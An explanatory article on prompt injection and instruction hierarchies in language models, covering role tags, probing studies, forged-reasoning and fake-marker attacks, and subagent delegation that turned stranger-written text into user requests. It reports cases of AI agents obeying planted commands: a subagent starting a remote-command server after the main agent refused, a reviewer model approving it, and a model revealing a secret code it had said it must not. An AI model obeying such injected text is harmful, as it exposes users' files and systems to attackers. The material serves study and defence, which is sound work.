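# Can language models be made to keep to an instruction hierarchy? Whether the flaw can be fixed, and what partial defences achieve

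## What is the flaw, and what would count as fixing it?

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Companies build chatbots and office assistants on such models, and the input comes from several sources. The company behind the product writes standing instructions, the user makes requests, and emails, web pages and files provide material to work on. The model receives all of this as one stream of text. The flaw is that it can follow instructions from the wrong part of the stream, such as a command that a stranger has written into an email. An instruction hierarchy is an attempt to fix this in the model itself by ranking the sources and training the model to follow the higher one when two conflict.

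### One stream, with labels

The model receives the whole conversation as a single stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a number from a fixed vocabulary. To distinguish the participants, the software around the model (the harness) assigns each message a role, meaning its source, and marks the role with special tokens reserved for that purpose.

*OpenAI Harmony Response Format* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a typical case, the Harmony format for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Each message consists of a start marker, the name of the role, a second marker, the content and an end marker. The start marker is just entry 200006 in the vocabulary. The five roles are system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. The system message contains housekeeping information such as the current date. The developer message contains what most people call the system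 prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the input.

A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a search engine or a mail client, and a model that acts through tools is an agent. The model writes out a call and stops. The harness runs the program, adds the result to the list under the tool role, and runs the model again on the longer list. A stranger's email therefore ends up in the same list as the developer's instructions, and only the role tag formally marks the difference. The tag is usually right because the application sets it, not the model, as OpenAI (2025) points out in its *Model Spec*, the public document on how its models should behave. The problem is that the model may not act on the tag.

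### An invoice with a second message in it

Suppose an accounts clerk uses an email assistant that can read the inbox, open company files and send mail. Its developer has written in the system prompt that company files must not leave the firm. The clerk asks for a summary of the day's invoices. One of the morning's emails, apparently from a supplier, contains an ordinary invoice and a request, invisible to a person reading it on screen, to forward the firm's files to an outside address. The assistant should summarise the invoices and ignore the request. If it obeys the request, it sends the files out, and the clerk may well still get the summary and notice nothing.

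The danger was still mostly theoretical when OpenAI researchers used a similar email assistant as their opening example in 2024, but it has since become real. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) cites EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in which a poisoned email led to the theft of sensitive data without the user doing anything. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) reported no significant adoption of the technique by attackers. Eleven months later, the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants, according to Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026). The closest match to the clerk's case is a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026, described in Trent's *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (2026). Fraudsters sent financial controllers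 fake invoices for around $88,000. The emails used a forged reply chain and a discount about to expire to persuade the human reader, and contained invisible instructions for any email agent that opened them.

### The ranking as a rule

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the hierarchy an exact form. The order is system, developer, user, tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, where a response includes any tool calls the model makes. Each rank i, from the top down, has a set Cᵢ of responses that would satisfy its instructions. The set of permitted responses then changes at each step as follows:

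Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response lies in both sets;
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise.

In words, the model keeps a rank's demand if some response can still satisfy everything accepted so far, and drops the demand if none can. In the clerk's case the steps run like this:

| Rank | Demand | Can some response still satisfy everything? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Give no help with crime | Yes | All responses that give no such help |
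| Developer | Help staff with email; let no company file leave the firm | Yes | Help with email that keeps files inside |
| User | Summarise today's invoices | Yes | Invoice summaries, with files kept inside |
| Tool | Forward the files to an outside address | No | The same invoice summaries |

Now suppose the clerk had added "answer in Spanish". The user ranks below the developer, but a Spanish summary breaks none of the developer's rules, so the demand stays and the permitted set shrinks to summaries in Spanish. Following compatible requests like this one matters as much as rejecting conflicting ones. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper that proposed the idea, calls compatible requests "aligned" and notes that a model could escape injections by never following lower-ranked instructions, but would then be much less useful. For the same reason,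 Guo and colleagues include tasks in which the higher-ranked message gives a password and states that it is not confidential, and a model fails if it refuses to reveal the password. Refusing or ignoring a harmless request because it looks like an attack is called over-refusal.

The table gives the right result only because the developer thought to prohibit forwarding. Without that prohibition, the rule alone would wrongly let the email's demand stand, because a single response could both summarise the invoices as the user asked and forward the files. No developer can list in advance everything that a stranger might ask for.

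Both OpenAI documents close this gap. Wallace and colleagues count any request unrelated to the task as "misaligned", and in their training data they treated every instruction found through browsing or tool use as misaligned. The OpenAI Model Spec gives tool outputs, quoted text and attachments no authority by default. The model should treat an instruction inside them as information about the email, which it may report to the clerk but should not act on. Under the rule, the tool rank therefore adds no constraint unless a higher rank has given it authority.

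But people often delegate their authority. A clerk who says "do whatever Maria's email asks" has delegated it to a tool output, and a programmer who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to follow the project's README file. Under the OpenAI document, the model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. This is sensible, but it means the hierarchy companies want is only partly a mechanical rule, because it also depends on the model guessing correctly what the user meant.

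### Who is attacking whom

In the first public cases, the user typed the attack directly, with no email or third party involved. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which he told GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an order to ignore the translation and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. A day later the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Developers were then building products by joining their own instruction and the user's text into a single string and sending it to the model. Within days Twitter users got a recruitment startup's bot to threaten the American president.

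These are direct prompt injections, in which the user is the attacker and the target is whoever wrote the higher-ranked instructions. It would also be a direct prompt injection if the clerk tried to persuade the assistant to release payroll files that the developer had restricted.

Greshake and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that the attacker need not be the user. Someone can plant instructions in material that a model is likely to retrieve. The paper showed this working against real products, including Bing's chat assistant. In an indirect prompt injection, such as the invoice email, the user is usually the victim, and the attacker may never use the product. Definitions of "prompt injection" vary. OpenAI's 2025 explainer uses the term only for attacks by a third party, so a company's figures for prompt injection may leave out attempts by its own users.

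A ranking by role doesn't distinguish a user's own words from text the user has pasted, because it depends only on the channel through which text arrived. In one example in the OpenAI Model Spec, a user copies a web article into a message and asks for an email based on it, without noticing that the article ends with a request to search the mailbox for social security numbers and send them away. The article is correctly tagged "user", since the user sent it, but its provenance, meaning where it came from and so how far it deserves trust, is a web page. The Model Spec says the assistant should work out where the pasted part begins and ask before doing anything with serious consequences, which again requires judgement.

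In April 2024, Wallace and colleagues attributed these attacks to one cause. Models often gave the developer's text the same priority as text from strangers, as if a computer ran every program with full administrator rights. To fix this, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the ranking, with encouraging results. Their version placed system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. OpenAI later added a developer rank between system and user.

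A plain request for harmful content is a different problem, although attackers use many of the same tricks for it. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into writing a phishing email is trying to get around the model's safety training, an attack called a jailbreak. Wallace and colleagues observe that often no higher-ranked instruction forbids the request. A model could then follow the hierarchy perfectly and still write the email. If the provider puts a safety policy in the system message, the same request conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, and Guo and colleagues use the hierarchy against jailbreaks in this way.

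### Three meanings of "fixed"

People who disagree about whether this flaw can be fixed often mean different things by "fixed". They use at least three standards, and the flaw could be unfixable by one of them and already fixed by another.

The strictest is a *guarantee* that no input can cause a violation. In the notation above, the model's response falls inside the final permitted set for every possible input. Security engineers are used to wanting this. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that no number of automated tests could make him certain that some unforeseen phrasing would not get through, and that a protection that worked in 99% of cases would only delay the first successful exploit. For example, if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 500 emails has a better than 99%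 chance of getting at least one through.

A guarantee also needs an exact test for violations. Such a test is easy to write for "never reveal this PIN" but much harder for "do what the clerk would have wanted". Guo and colleagues restricted their training tasks to ones that a short program can grade. OpenAI does not offer a guarantee for its own models. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that they do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and that no training process can cover every situation.

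A weaker standard is *deterrence*, under which violations still happen but are too rare or too costly to be worth an attacker's while. Whether a given success rate deters attackers depends on how much an attempt costs and how much a success earns. Suppose that a hidden message in one of those October invoices earned the sender the full $88,000 when it worked, and that each email cost one cent to send. The scheme would break even at one success in 8.8 million emails. Real fraudsters have other expenses, and few would collect the whole sum. Their largest expense is probably the work of finding a wording that gets past a given model, which better training can make harder. Even so, a failure rate low enough to protect a corner shop may not protect a bank, where a success could earn more. OpenAI is describing deterrence when it compares prompt injection with scams on the web, expects the struggle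 to continue, and hopes to make its systems as safe as a trustworthy and "security-savvy" colleague, since such colleagues still fall for scams now and then.

The third standard is *containment*, which is met if no serious harm follows even when an attacker fools the model. It depends on the whole product, not just the model. For example, the clerk's assistant might have no tool for sending files, or the harness might hold every outgoing message until the clerk approves it. OpenAI already uses such measures, including confirmation before a purchase and sandboxes that limit what a program run by the model can change. Containment could still hold if a guarantee were proved impossible, or if attacks had a high success rate in a test where success means only that the model tried to send the files.

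However, containment covers only the harms that someone has listed, and the list tends to be too short. An assistant that cannot send anything can still write a false summary. If the hidden text in the invoice gave a different bank account and the assistant reported it as the supplier's new details, the clerk would pay the wrong person, even though no file had left the firm and no forbidden tool had run.

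## Why do models obey the wrong source?

When the supplier's email reaches the clerk's assistant, a role tag correctly marks it as tool output. If the assistant still obeys the email and forwards the files, the tag has failed to control the model's behaviour. This happens partly because the tag is only one of several signals the model uses to identify who is speaking. Models can also obey the wrong source because the harness sometimes puts a stranger's text under the wrong tag before the model runs.

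### What happens to the tag inside the model

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in a table. The table usually has one row per token, so the word "forward" starts as the same vector whether the clerk or a stranger wrote it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate starting vectors for instructions and data.

Any difference between the two must therefore come from context, through an operation called attention. Each layer of the model updates the vector at every position by mixing in information from earlier positions. Leaving out some details, the update for the vector h at position t is

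hₜ ← hₜ + Σ aₜₛ W hₛ, summed over all positions s up to t.

W is a matrix learned in training. The weights aₜₛ are positive and add up to one, and the model computes them from the vectors for each input. The role tag occupies one of the positions s. If the trained model gives that position a large weight, the vector for "forward" in the email soon reflects that the word came from a tool. But the formula treats the tag like any other token and doesn't check permissions. The surrounding words feed into the same vector, and they also hint at who is speaking.

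This makes mistakes possible but not inevitable. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that finding the true role of a piece of text is easy. An outsider cannot produce the special tokens that separate messages. If an email contains the characters of a start marker, the software splits them into ordinary tokens. The model only has to look back to the last real marker and read the role name after it, which a two-layer network could do.

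Ordinary training does little to teach a model to rank instructions by their source. User messages usually read like requests, and tool outputs usually read like web pages or data files, so a model that infers the source from the wording is almost always right. This method fails when a tool output reads like a user's request. Such outputs are rare in training data, but an attacker can easily create one.

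### How little the tag counted in older models

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure the problem from a model's outputs. They run the model twice on the same task and data, placing an unrelated instruction among the instructions in one run and inside the data in the other. They define separation as the average difference between the two output distributions, so a model that treats the unrelated instruction the same way in both places scores zero.

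A practical version needs only the outputs. Each extra instruction has a "witness", a word that should appear in the answer if the model carries the instruction out. The score is then

separation = (cases where the witness appears only when the extra instruction is among the instructions) ÷ (all cases where it appears when the extra instruction is among the instructions).

Willison's *SEP Dataset* gives a simplified version of one of the 9,160 test cases, in which the model is asked to modernise the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*. The data ends with a request to name the river that runs through London, and the witness, the word that shows the model followed that request, is "Thames". Willison, judging the models of early 2024, answered the question in the paper's title with "we can't". The test is also strict, because naming the Thames harms nobody and some users might welcome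 the answer.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested whether six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, follow system messages over conflicting user messages. The tasks were ordinary writing requests with two contradictory rules, such as using at least ten sentences and using fewer than five. Given one rule alone, the models complied 75% to 91% of the time. When the system message gave one rule and the user gave the other, the models followed the system message between 10% and 46% of the time on average, depending on the model.

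Social cues influenced models more than roles did. In one variant, Geng and colleagues put both rules in a single user message and attributed one to a large majority of experts. Among replies that followed exactly one rule, GPT-4o-mini followed the one attributed to the experts 78% of the time, whereas it followed the system message over the user message only 48% of the time. The researchers suggest that models learn social rankings from the human text they first train on and encounter role tags only later. This is plausible, though their experiments do not test it.

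### Measuring who the model takes the speaker to be

Tests of behaviour can't show whether a model that obeys the wrong source has misidentified the source, or has identified it correctly and ignored its rank. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) introduces role probes to help distinguish the two. The probes estimate the role that a model internally assigns to each token.

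Tags and style go together in normal conversations, so a probe trained on such conversations could pick up either. The researchers instead took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in turn in five different tags: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own private reasoning. They then trained the probe, a simple linear classifier, on the model's vectors for these passages. The wording was identical under all five tags, so the probe could learn only the difference the tags made. For each token in new text, it gives a probability for every role. The researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of private reasoning "CoTness", after "chain of thought".

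They then tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness with the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. In that last case, its Userness was only 2%. The result was similar in the case closest to the clerk's email, where they placed real user messages under tool tags. Across four models, these messages kept a Userness of 76% to 88%, and their "Toolness" never exceeded 20%. So text that reads like a user's message puts the model in nearly the same internal state as text that carries the user tag.

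An attacker can exploit this by imitating whichever role the model trusts most. The researchers added forged reasoning, written in the model's own style, to 313 harmful requests. Six OpenAI models, which complied with at most 4% of such requests without the forgery, became much more compliant. Three of them complied with more than 80%, and the other three, all GPT-5 models, with 17% to 52%. In a second test, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a secret file. The command alone succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on all but one model, and in 26% on that one. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rates to between 56% and 70%.

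Persuasion doesn't seem to explain these results, because absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When another model rephrased the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing the style, success fell from 61% to 10%. The forged text's average CoTness also fell, from 79% to 29%. Before the rephrasing, it was higher than the 68% average for the model's real reasoning.

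The probe readings, taken before the model writes anything, also predict which attacks succeed. Among 626 attempts with forged reasoning, 9% succeeded in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest. The researchers also tried 1,000 times to make an agent upload a file, using the same command each time but varying the text around it. In the group with the lowest Userness, 2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 70% in the group with the highest. Just stating that the command came from the user was often enough to raise its Userness.

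Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks, and that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal vectors. The first conclusion fits the evidence well. The second is too strong as a general statement, since they probed only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and later work complicates it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes an exploratory retest of such probes on a Qwen and a Gemma model, with harmless texts built on the same templates as the attacks. The scores were between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the signal is real but can be much weaker than the first results suggest.

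### Fake markers and position

Besides style, an attacker can copy the markers that separate messages. Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a snippet had come from a tool. In some conversations the wording suggested the wrong role, and in others the attacker had imitated the markers using ordinary characters. Misleading wording hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake markers did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading wording.

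Combining the two is effective on much newer models than those Geng and colleagues tested. Edelman and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with malicious commands hidden in tool outputs. Models refuse some of these commands even when a real user gives them, so the fair comparison is between a real and a fake user. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the malicious tasks for the real user and 47.8% for a fake user inside a tool output. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 28.6% and 29.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 was best at distinguishing real users from fake ones, but the fake user was still 63% as effective as the real one. The attacker in this test could insert any characters, and a product that filters out imitation markers would be harder to fool.

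The role a model assigns to text also depends on the text's position in the input. Ye and colleagues found that "Systemness" declined steadily with distance from the start, and that inserting real system tags made no difference. This may explain why the later parts of long system prompts have less influence.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested the effect of position separately in 14 open models. They kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and changed only how they were delivered. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, counting only replies that followed one of them. When the instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. When a developer's policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, every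 Qwen model followed the later lines most of the time. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 14 models followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a user message with the same label. One possible reason is that the system message also contains the tool definitions, next to the policy.

### Information that does not control the action

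A model can contain the right information and still act wrongly. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models the same command either as something to execute or as part of a note to summarise. They varied the quotation marks independently of the command's use, so that formatting could not reveal which use was intended. A probe distinguished the two uses with a score of 0.92, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, in both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only length, position and formatting scored 0.51.

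So these models do represent the difference between instructions and data, at least when the request labels them truthfully. The researchers then edited the Qwen model's vectors along the direction that separates the two, in a test where it had to choose between two tools. Edits in layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice, although the distinction was already readable there, while edits in layers 18 to 22 changed it in 82% to 98% of cases. Finding a readable distinction at a given layer therefore doesn't show that it controls the model's behaviour there.

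Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found a related gap in conflicts between system and user. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of these conflicts. Yet a probe on its vectors predicted which side it would follow with 97% accuracy before the answer began, compared with 80% when using only the prompt's features. Pushing the vectors in a suitable direction raised obedience to the system from 13% to 53% on four kinds of formatting conflict, so the model could have obeyed far more often than it did. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, likewise found clear internal signs that models detect conflicts between system and user, but the models resolved conflicts consistently only when social cues were involved.

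### Missing, misranking or not following through

In models that reason in writing before they answer, the reasoning gives another view of what went wrong. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, sort each failure by the first step that broke:

- The model misses or misstates a relevant instruction (an identification failure).
- It notes the relevant instructions but ranks them wrongly or overlooks the conflict (a resolution failure).
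- It reasons correctly and then gives an answer that breaks the rule anyway (a realization failure).

Kariyappa and Suh took conflicting system and user messages and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between them. A program checked each answer, and an evaluator model read the reasoning behind each failure. That written reasoning can show whether the model mentioned the right rule, though Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that it is an imperfect record of what happens inside the model.

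The main type of failure varied by model and test. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly ranked instructions wrongly in short conversations and increasingly missed them in long ones. Gemma-4-31B-IT's failures also shifted towards missed instructions as conversations grew, but it failed much less often overall. In the safety tests, where a user tried to extract protected text or override a protective instruction, Gemma rarely failed, and most of Qwen's failures came from ranking instructions wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at the last step. In one safety example, a model wrote that it must not reveal a secret code, then revealed it while describing its system instructions as pseudocode.

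A longer conversation can be enough to make a model break a rule, even when it recognises the conflict. In another test, the system message told Gemma to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. Gemma kept to English in 61.7% of cases after one intervening exchange and in none after eight. When asked separately whether the request conflicted with the system message, it was almost always right, however many exchanges had intervened.

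Kariyappa and Suh used this ability in two repairs that need no new training. In the first, a second run of the same model checks the input for conflicts while the main run begins its answer. If it finds one, the main run restarts with a warning. In the second, the model reviews its finished draft and rewrites it if necessary. The review worked better on formatting rules, where it cut failures by 81% to 99% in Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. It also made a typical answer from Gemma take 48% longer, compared with 17% for the input check.

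Both repairs did worse against an adaptive attack, in which another model revised its attempt up to eight times after seeing the responses. The input check reduced the share of successful attacks by 56% for Gemma, 45% for GPT-5.3, and less for Claude. The check had flagged almost all the attacks that still succeeded, but the model broke the rule despite receiving the warning.

### When the harness applies the wrong tag

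In all the failures so far, the tag is correct but the model misreads or disregards it. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, studied six coding agents whose harnesses sometimes attach the wrong tag. These agents can delegate part of a job to a subagent, a separate run of the model with its own input. The harness delivers the delegated task to the subagent as a user message, although the human user never wrote it. If the first agent copied the task from a stranger's file, text that entered as tool output is now tagged as a user's request.

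In one test, files in a code repository contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex agent to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. The agent, running GPT-5.5, inspected the server and refused. When the instructions instead led it to delegate the step to a subagent, the subagent started the server. Codex has an optional reviewer, another model that approves or blocks risky actions. The reviewer rated the action high risk but allowed it on the grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action".

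He and colleagues tried 13 harmful goals, from stealing credentials to deleting a database, with up to ten attempts at each. Three known kinds of injection, including forged reasoning and fake user messages, achieved none of the goals on three of the six agents, at most one on two others, and up to seven on Google's Gemini CLI. Delegation achieved all 13 on every agent, including the three that offered an automatic reviewer. Its success rate per attempt ranged from 32% to 100%. Once the text had become a user message, the attack nearly always succeeded. Scheduled tasks and long-running goals can have the same effect, because the harness stores text and later sends it back as if the user had just written it.

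Fake user messages mostly failed here but worked well for Edelman and colleagues, probably because the requests were different. The study by He and colleagues left plainly malicious code in view, and the agents recognised it. Edelman and colleagues compared real and fake users making the same request, and many of their requests were harmless. A model that is good at spotting attacks can look secure in a test with obviously malicious code even if it is poor at telling who is speaking.

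The delegation result also shows that the real user tag has some effect, although it does not isolate that effect. A subagent starts without the first agent's view of the suspicious files, which may account for part of the difference.

In the clerk's case, a relabelled request to forward files would have the clerk's own authority, so a perfectly obedient model would forward them unless the developer had banned it. In another version of the attack, a stranger's text ends up in a subagent's system prompt, where it outranks even the user.

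### Which causes training could remove

Training can probably make models give the tag more weight. In the experiments by Laddha and colleagues, the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained on the hierarchy, followed the developer's policy in 63% and 76% of its conflicts with later lines, compared with at most 42% for any Qwen model. The families differ in other ways too, so training may not explain the whole gap. Missed instructions, wrong rankings and failures to follow through also look like ordinary weaknesses that better training could reduce, though nothing in these studies suggests that it would eliminate them.

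Guessing the role from style is a harder case. A correct rule exists and a small network can represent it, so training could in principle remove the fault, unless the shared starting vectors impose a limit, as they do according to one impossibility proof. In practice, training may replace one shortcut with another. After Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading wording, it resisted new examples of the same kind but remained vulnerable to fake markers in Qwen's own format. Training against fake markers gave no protection against misleading wording. In a much smaller model they built to study the process, training against misleading wording shifted attention from the style of the text to the nearest role name, whether real or fake.

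They accept that future training data may remove role spoofing entirely, but a good score on known attacks would not prove that a model had learned the correct rule. Their remedy is a probe that compares the role the harness has already given each message with the role the model has internally assigned, and raises an alarm when they differ. It separated spoofed from clean inputs almost perfectly in their tests, but it cannot catch an injection that doesn't imitate another role.

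Even when a model reads a correct tag correctly, it still has to judge how much authority the user meant to delegate. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email asking when a product will be released, which is data if the user wants a summary of the inbox but a request to act on if the user wants the emails answered. Training can improve this judgement, but no fixed label on the email can replace it.

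Training the model to obey tags cannot correct a tag that the harness got wrong. It could make matters worse, since the model would follow the relabelled text more reliably. The harness would have to record where text came from and pass that record on with every delegated task, stored goal and scheduled message. This is difficult when an agent writes the delegated task in its own words, because one sentence may then combine the clerk's request with a suggestion from the stranger's email.

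## Why do many experts think it can never be fully fixed, and who disagrees?

Many security experts doubt that any language model will ever act on the tags without fail, even if the harness tags every sentence correctly. Their reasons come from databases, the way instructions work in ordinary language, a decade of research on image recognition, and the arithmetic of repeated attacks. The companies that build the models don't guarantee it either, but they argue that they can make successful attacks rare and expensive.

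### What databases have and language models lack

SQL injection, the attack that gave prompt injection its name, has a cure. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose the clerk's firm has a web page for looking up invoices by supplier. A careless programmer builds each command by joining pieces of text: the command itself, a quotation mark, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the name early, and the database runs whatever follows as a command, which might delete every invoice. The cure is a parameterised query, which takes two lines:

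```
query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?"
database.execute(query, [supplier_name])
```

The first line is the complete command, with a question mark where the name belongs. The second line passes the name separately. The database runs only the first line as a command and only compares the name with the entries in its supplier column. If a visitor types a command instead of a name, the database searches for a supplier with that text as its name and finds none.

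When Willison named prompt injection in 2022, he wanted the same for language models, with one parameter for the instructions and others for the data. A few days later, in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, Willison (2022) called enforced separation the only approach he would trust, but guessed that it would be very hard to build. By April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. One GPT-3 model accepted instructions and input as separate parameters, but still followed commands placed in the input. Separate parameters don't help if the model processes both in the same way. Willison quoted the programmer known as Glyph, who argued that SQL injection exploits a syntax mistake that a programmer can correct, whereas a prompt in ordinary language has no formal syntax to correct.

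In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Its author, David C, worried that programmers who think the two attacks are alike will expect a similar cure. In his account, a model does not separate instructions from data and only predicts the next token. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks, as when a stranger's email gets the clerk's assistant to open company files. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model will always remain confusable, though he says only that there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

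Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, made a similar argument at a conference in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), he called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem, because models process everything as one token sequence and cannot reliably enforce privileges. The security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), made the same point about the instruction hierarchy, writing that no mechanism marks the privileges of tokens, so attackers can claim priority.

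This overstates the case a little, since role tags do mark privileges, but nothing forces the model to respect them. The SQL comparison therefore shows that the design of today's models doesn't guarantee the boundary. It doesn't show that training must fail in practice, or that a different design couldn't enforce the boundary. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing the attack is impossible in the general case. A reader replied in the comments that models reading a single undifferentiated stream may always be confusable, but that other architectures seemed possible.

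The assistant also differs from a database in a way that no architecture would remove. A database never has to understand the supplier's name, but the assistant has to understand the invoice to summarise it, and what it reads has to influence what it writes.

### When data should become instructions

Users can delegate their authority to a document, as when the clerk writes, "Do what the attached checklist says." That sentence turns the checklist from data into instructions, so no fixed boundary between the two is right for every request.

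In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that a complete fix is impossible. They use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. For example, a firm may properly send a payroll file to its accountant but not to a supplier. An attacker can misrepresent the flow (by claiming that an outside address is the accountant's), manipulate the norms (by inventing a new company policy), or mix an improper flow with legitimate ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow looks legitimate. A defender who tightens the norms to prevent this will block legitimate flows too.

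Real attacks already work this way. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that read like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It listed plausible chores and stated that the assistant had full authority to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for research on the day's emails. OpenAI says filters rarely catch such messages because recognising one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

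This argument applies to any reader who has to judge whether a request is legitimate, including a person, and not just to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a scammer in the 1990s and 2000s who telephoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. The managers knew that the orders came from a stranger on the telephone, but they were wrong about his authority. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly could make the same mistake, so a new architecture would not fully fix the flaw.

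But "always" is too strong unless the reader has only the text to go on. A clerk who receives new bank details by email can call the supplier on a number already on file, and nothing in the email can change the answer. A harness that allows mail only to approved addresses protects an assistant in a similar way. The argument therefore counts much more against a guarantee that relies on the model's judgement than against containment.

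It also has little force where a rule leaves no room for interpretation, such as "never reveal this PIN". In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) let two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, think for longer, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with an unambiguous test of failure, such as whether a web page could make the model print the word "COMPROMISED", attackers succeeded less often as the model thought for longer, and in many cases their success rate approached zero. With requests for harmful content, however, human graders often disagreed about whether an answer broke the policy, and attackers kept finding loopholes that longer thinking did not close.

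### The precedent of image recognition

Much of the pessimism comes from older research on image classifiers. Researchers have known for more than a decade that changes too small for a person to see can make a classifier mislabel a picture. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. In a 2024 talk quoted by Zaremba and colleagues, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini summed up the search for a defence: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

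Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness of language models to adversarial examples and reports an academic consensus that this weakness is "not fully solvable" by training alone. The paper adds that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings.

The formula for adversarial training, the leading defence, helps to explain why. Ordinary training looks for a model f that makes the average loss L small, where the loss measures how far the answer f(x) is from the correct answer y. Adversarial training first lets an opponent make the worst change t from a set T of changes that should not affect the answer:

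min over f of the average of [ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

With pictures, researchers can define T exactly, for instance by letting each pixel value change by at most 4/255 of its range. Even then, the strongest model that Zaremba and colleagues cite, which trained on about five billion examples, classified only 71% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 84% of clean ones. With language, nobody can list T in advance. In the clerk's case, it would have to include every possible email that leaves the clerk's request unchanged. Developers therefore train against the attacks they know, which leaves attackers to look for others.

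The precedent of image classifiers is still an imperfect guide, because a reasoning model, unlike a classifier, can work out whose instruction it is reading before it answers. The o1 experiments suggest that this helps even against attacks the model has not trained on. But Zaremba and colleagues say the model must also be able to separate the parts of its input, and must have a clear policy and know it. Their experiments test only how well the model applies such a policy, and the SQL comparison casts doubt on whether it can separate the parts.

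The benefit of extra thinking may also depend on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested models that read both pictures and text. A model given adversarial training throughout became more robust when it had more computing power to answer, while one given only light adversarial training gained little. The benefit depended heavily on how closely the attacked pictures resembled the training data.

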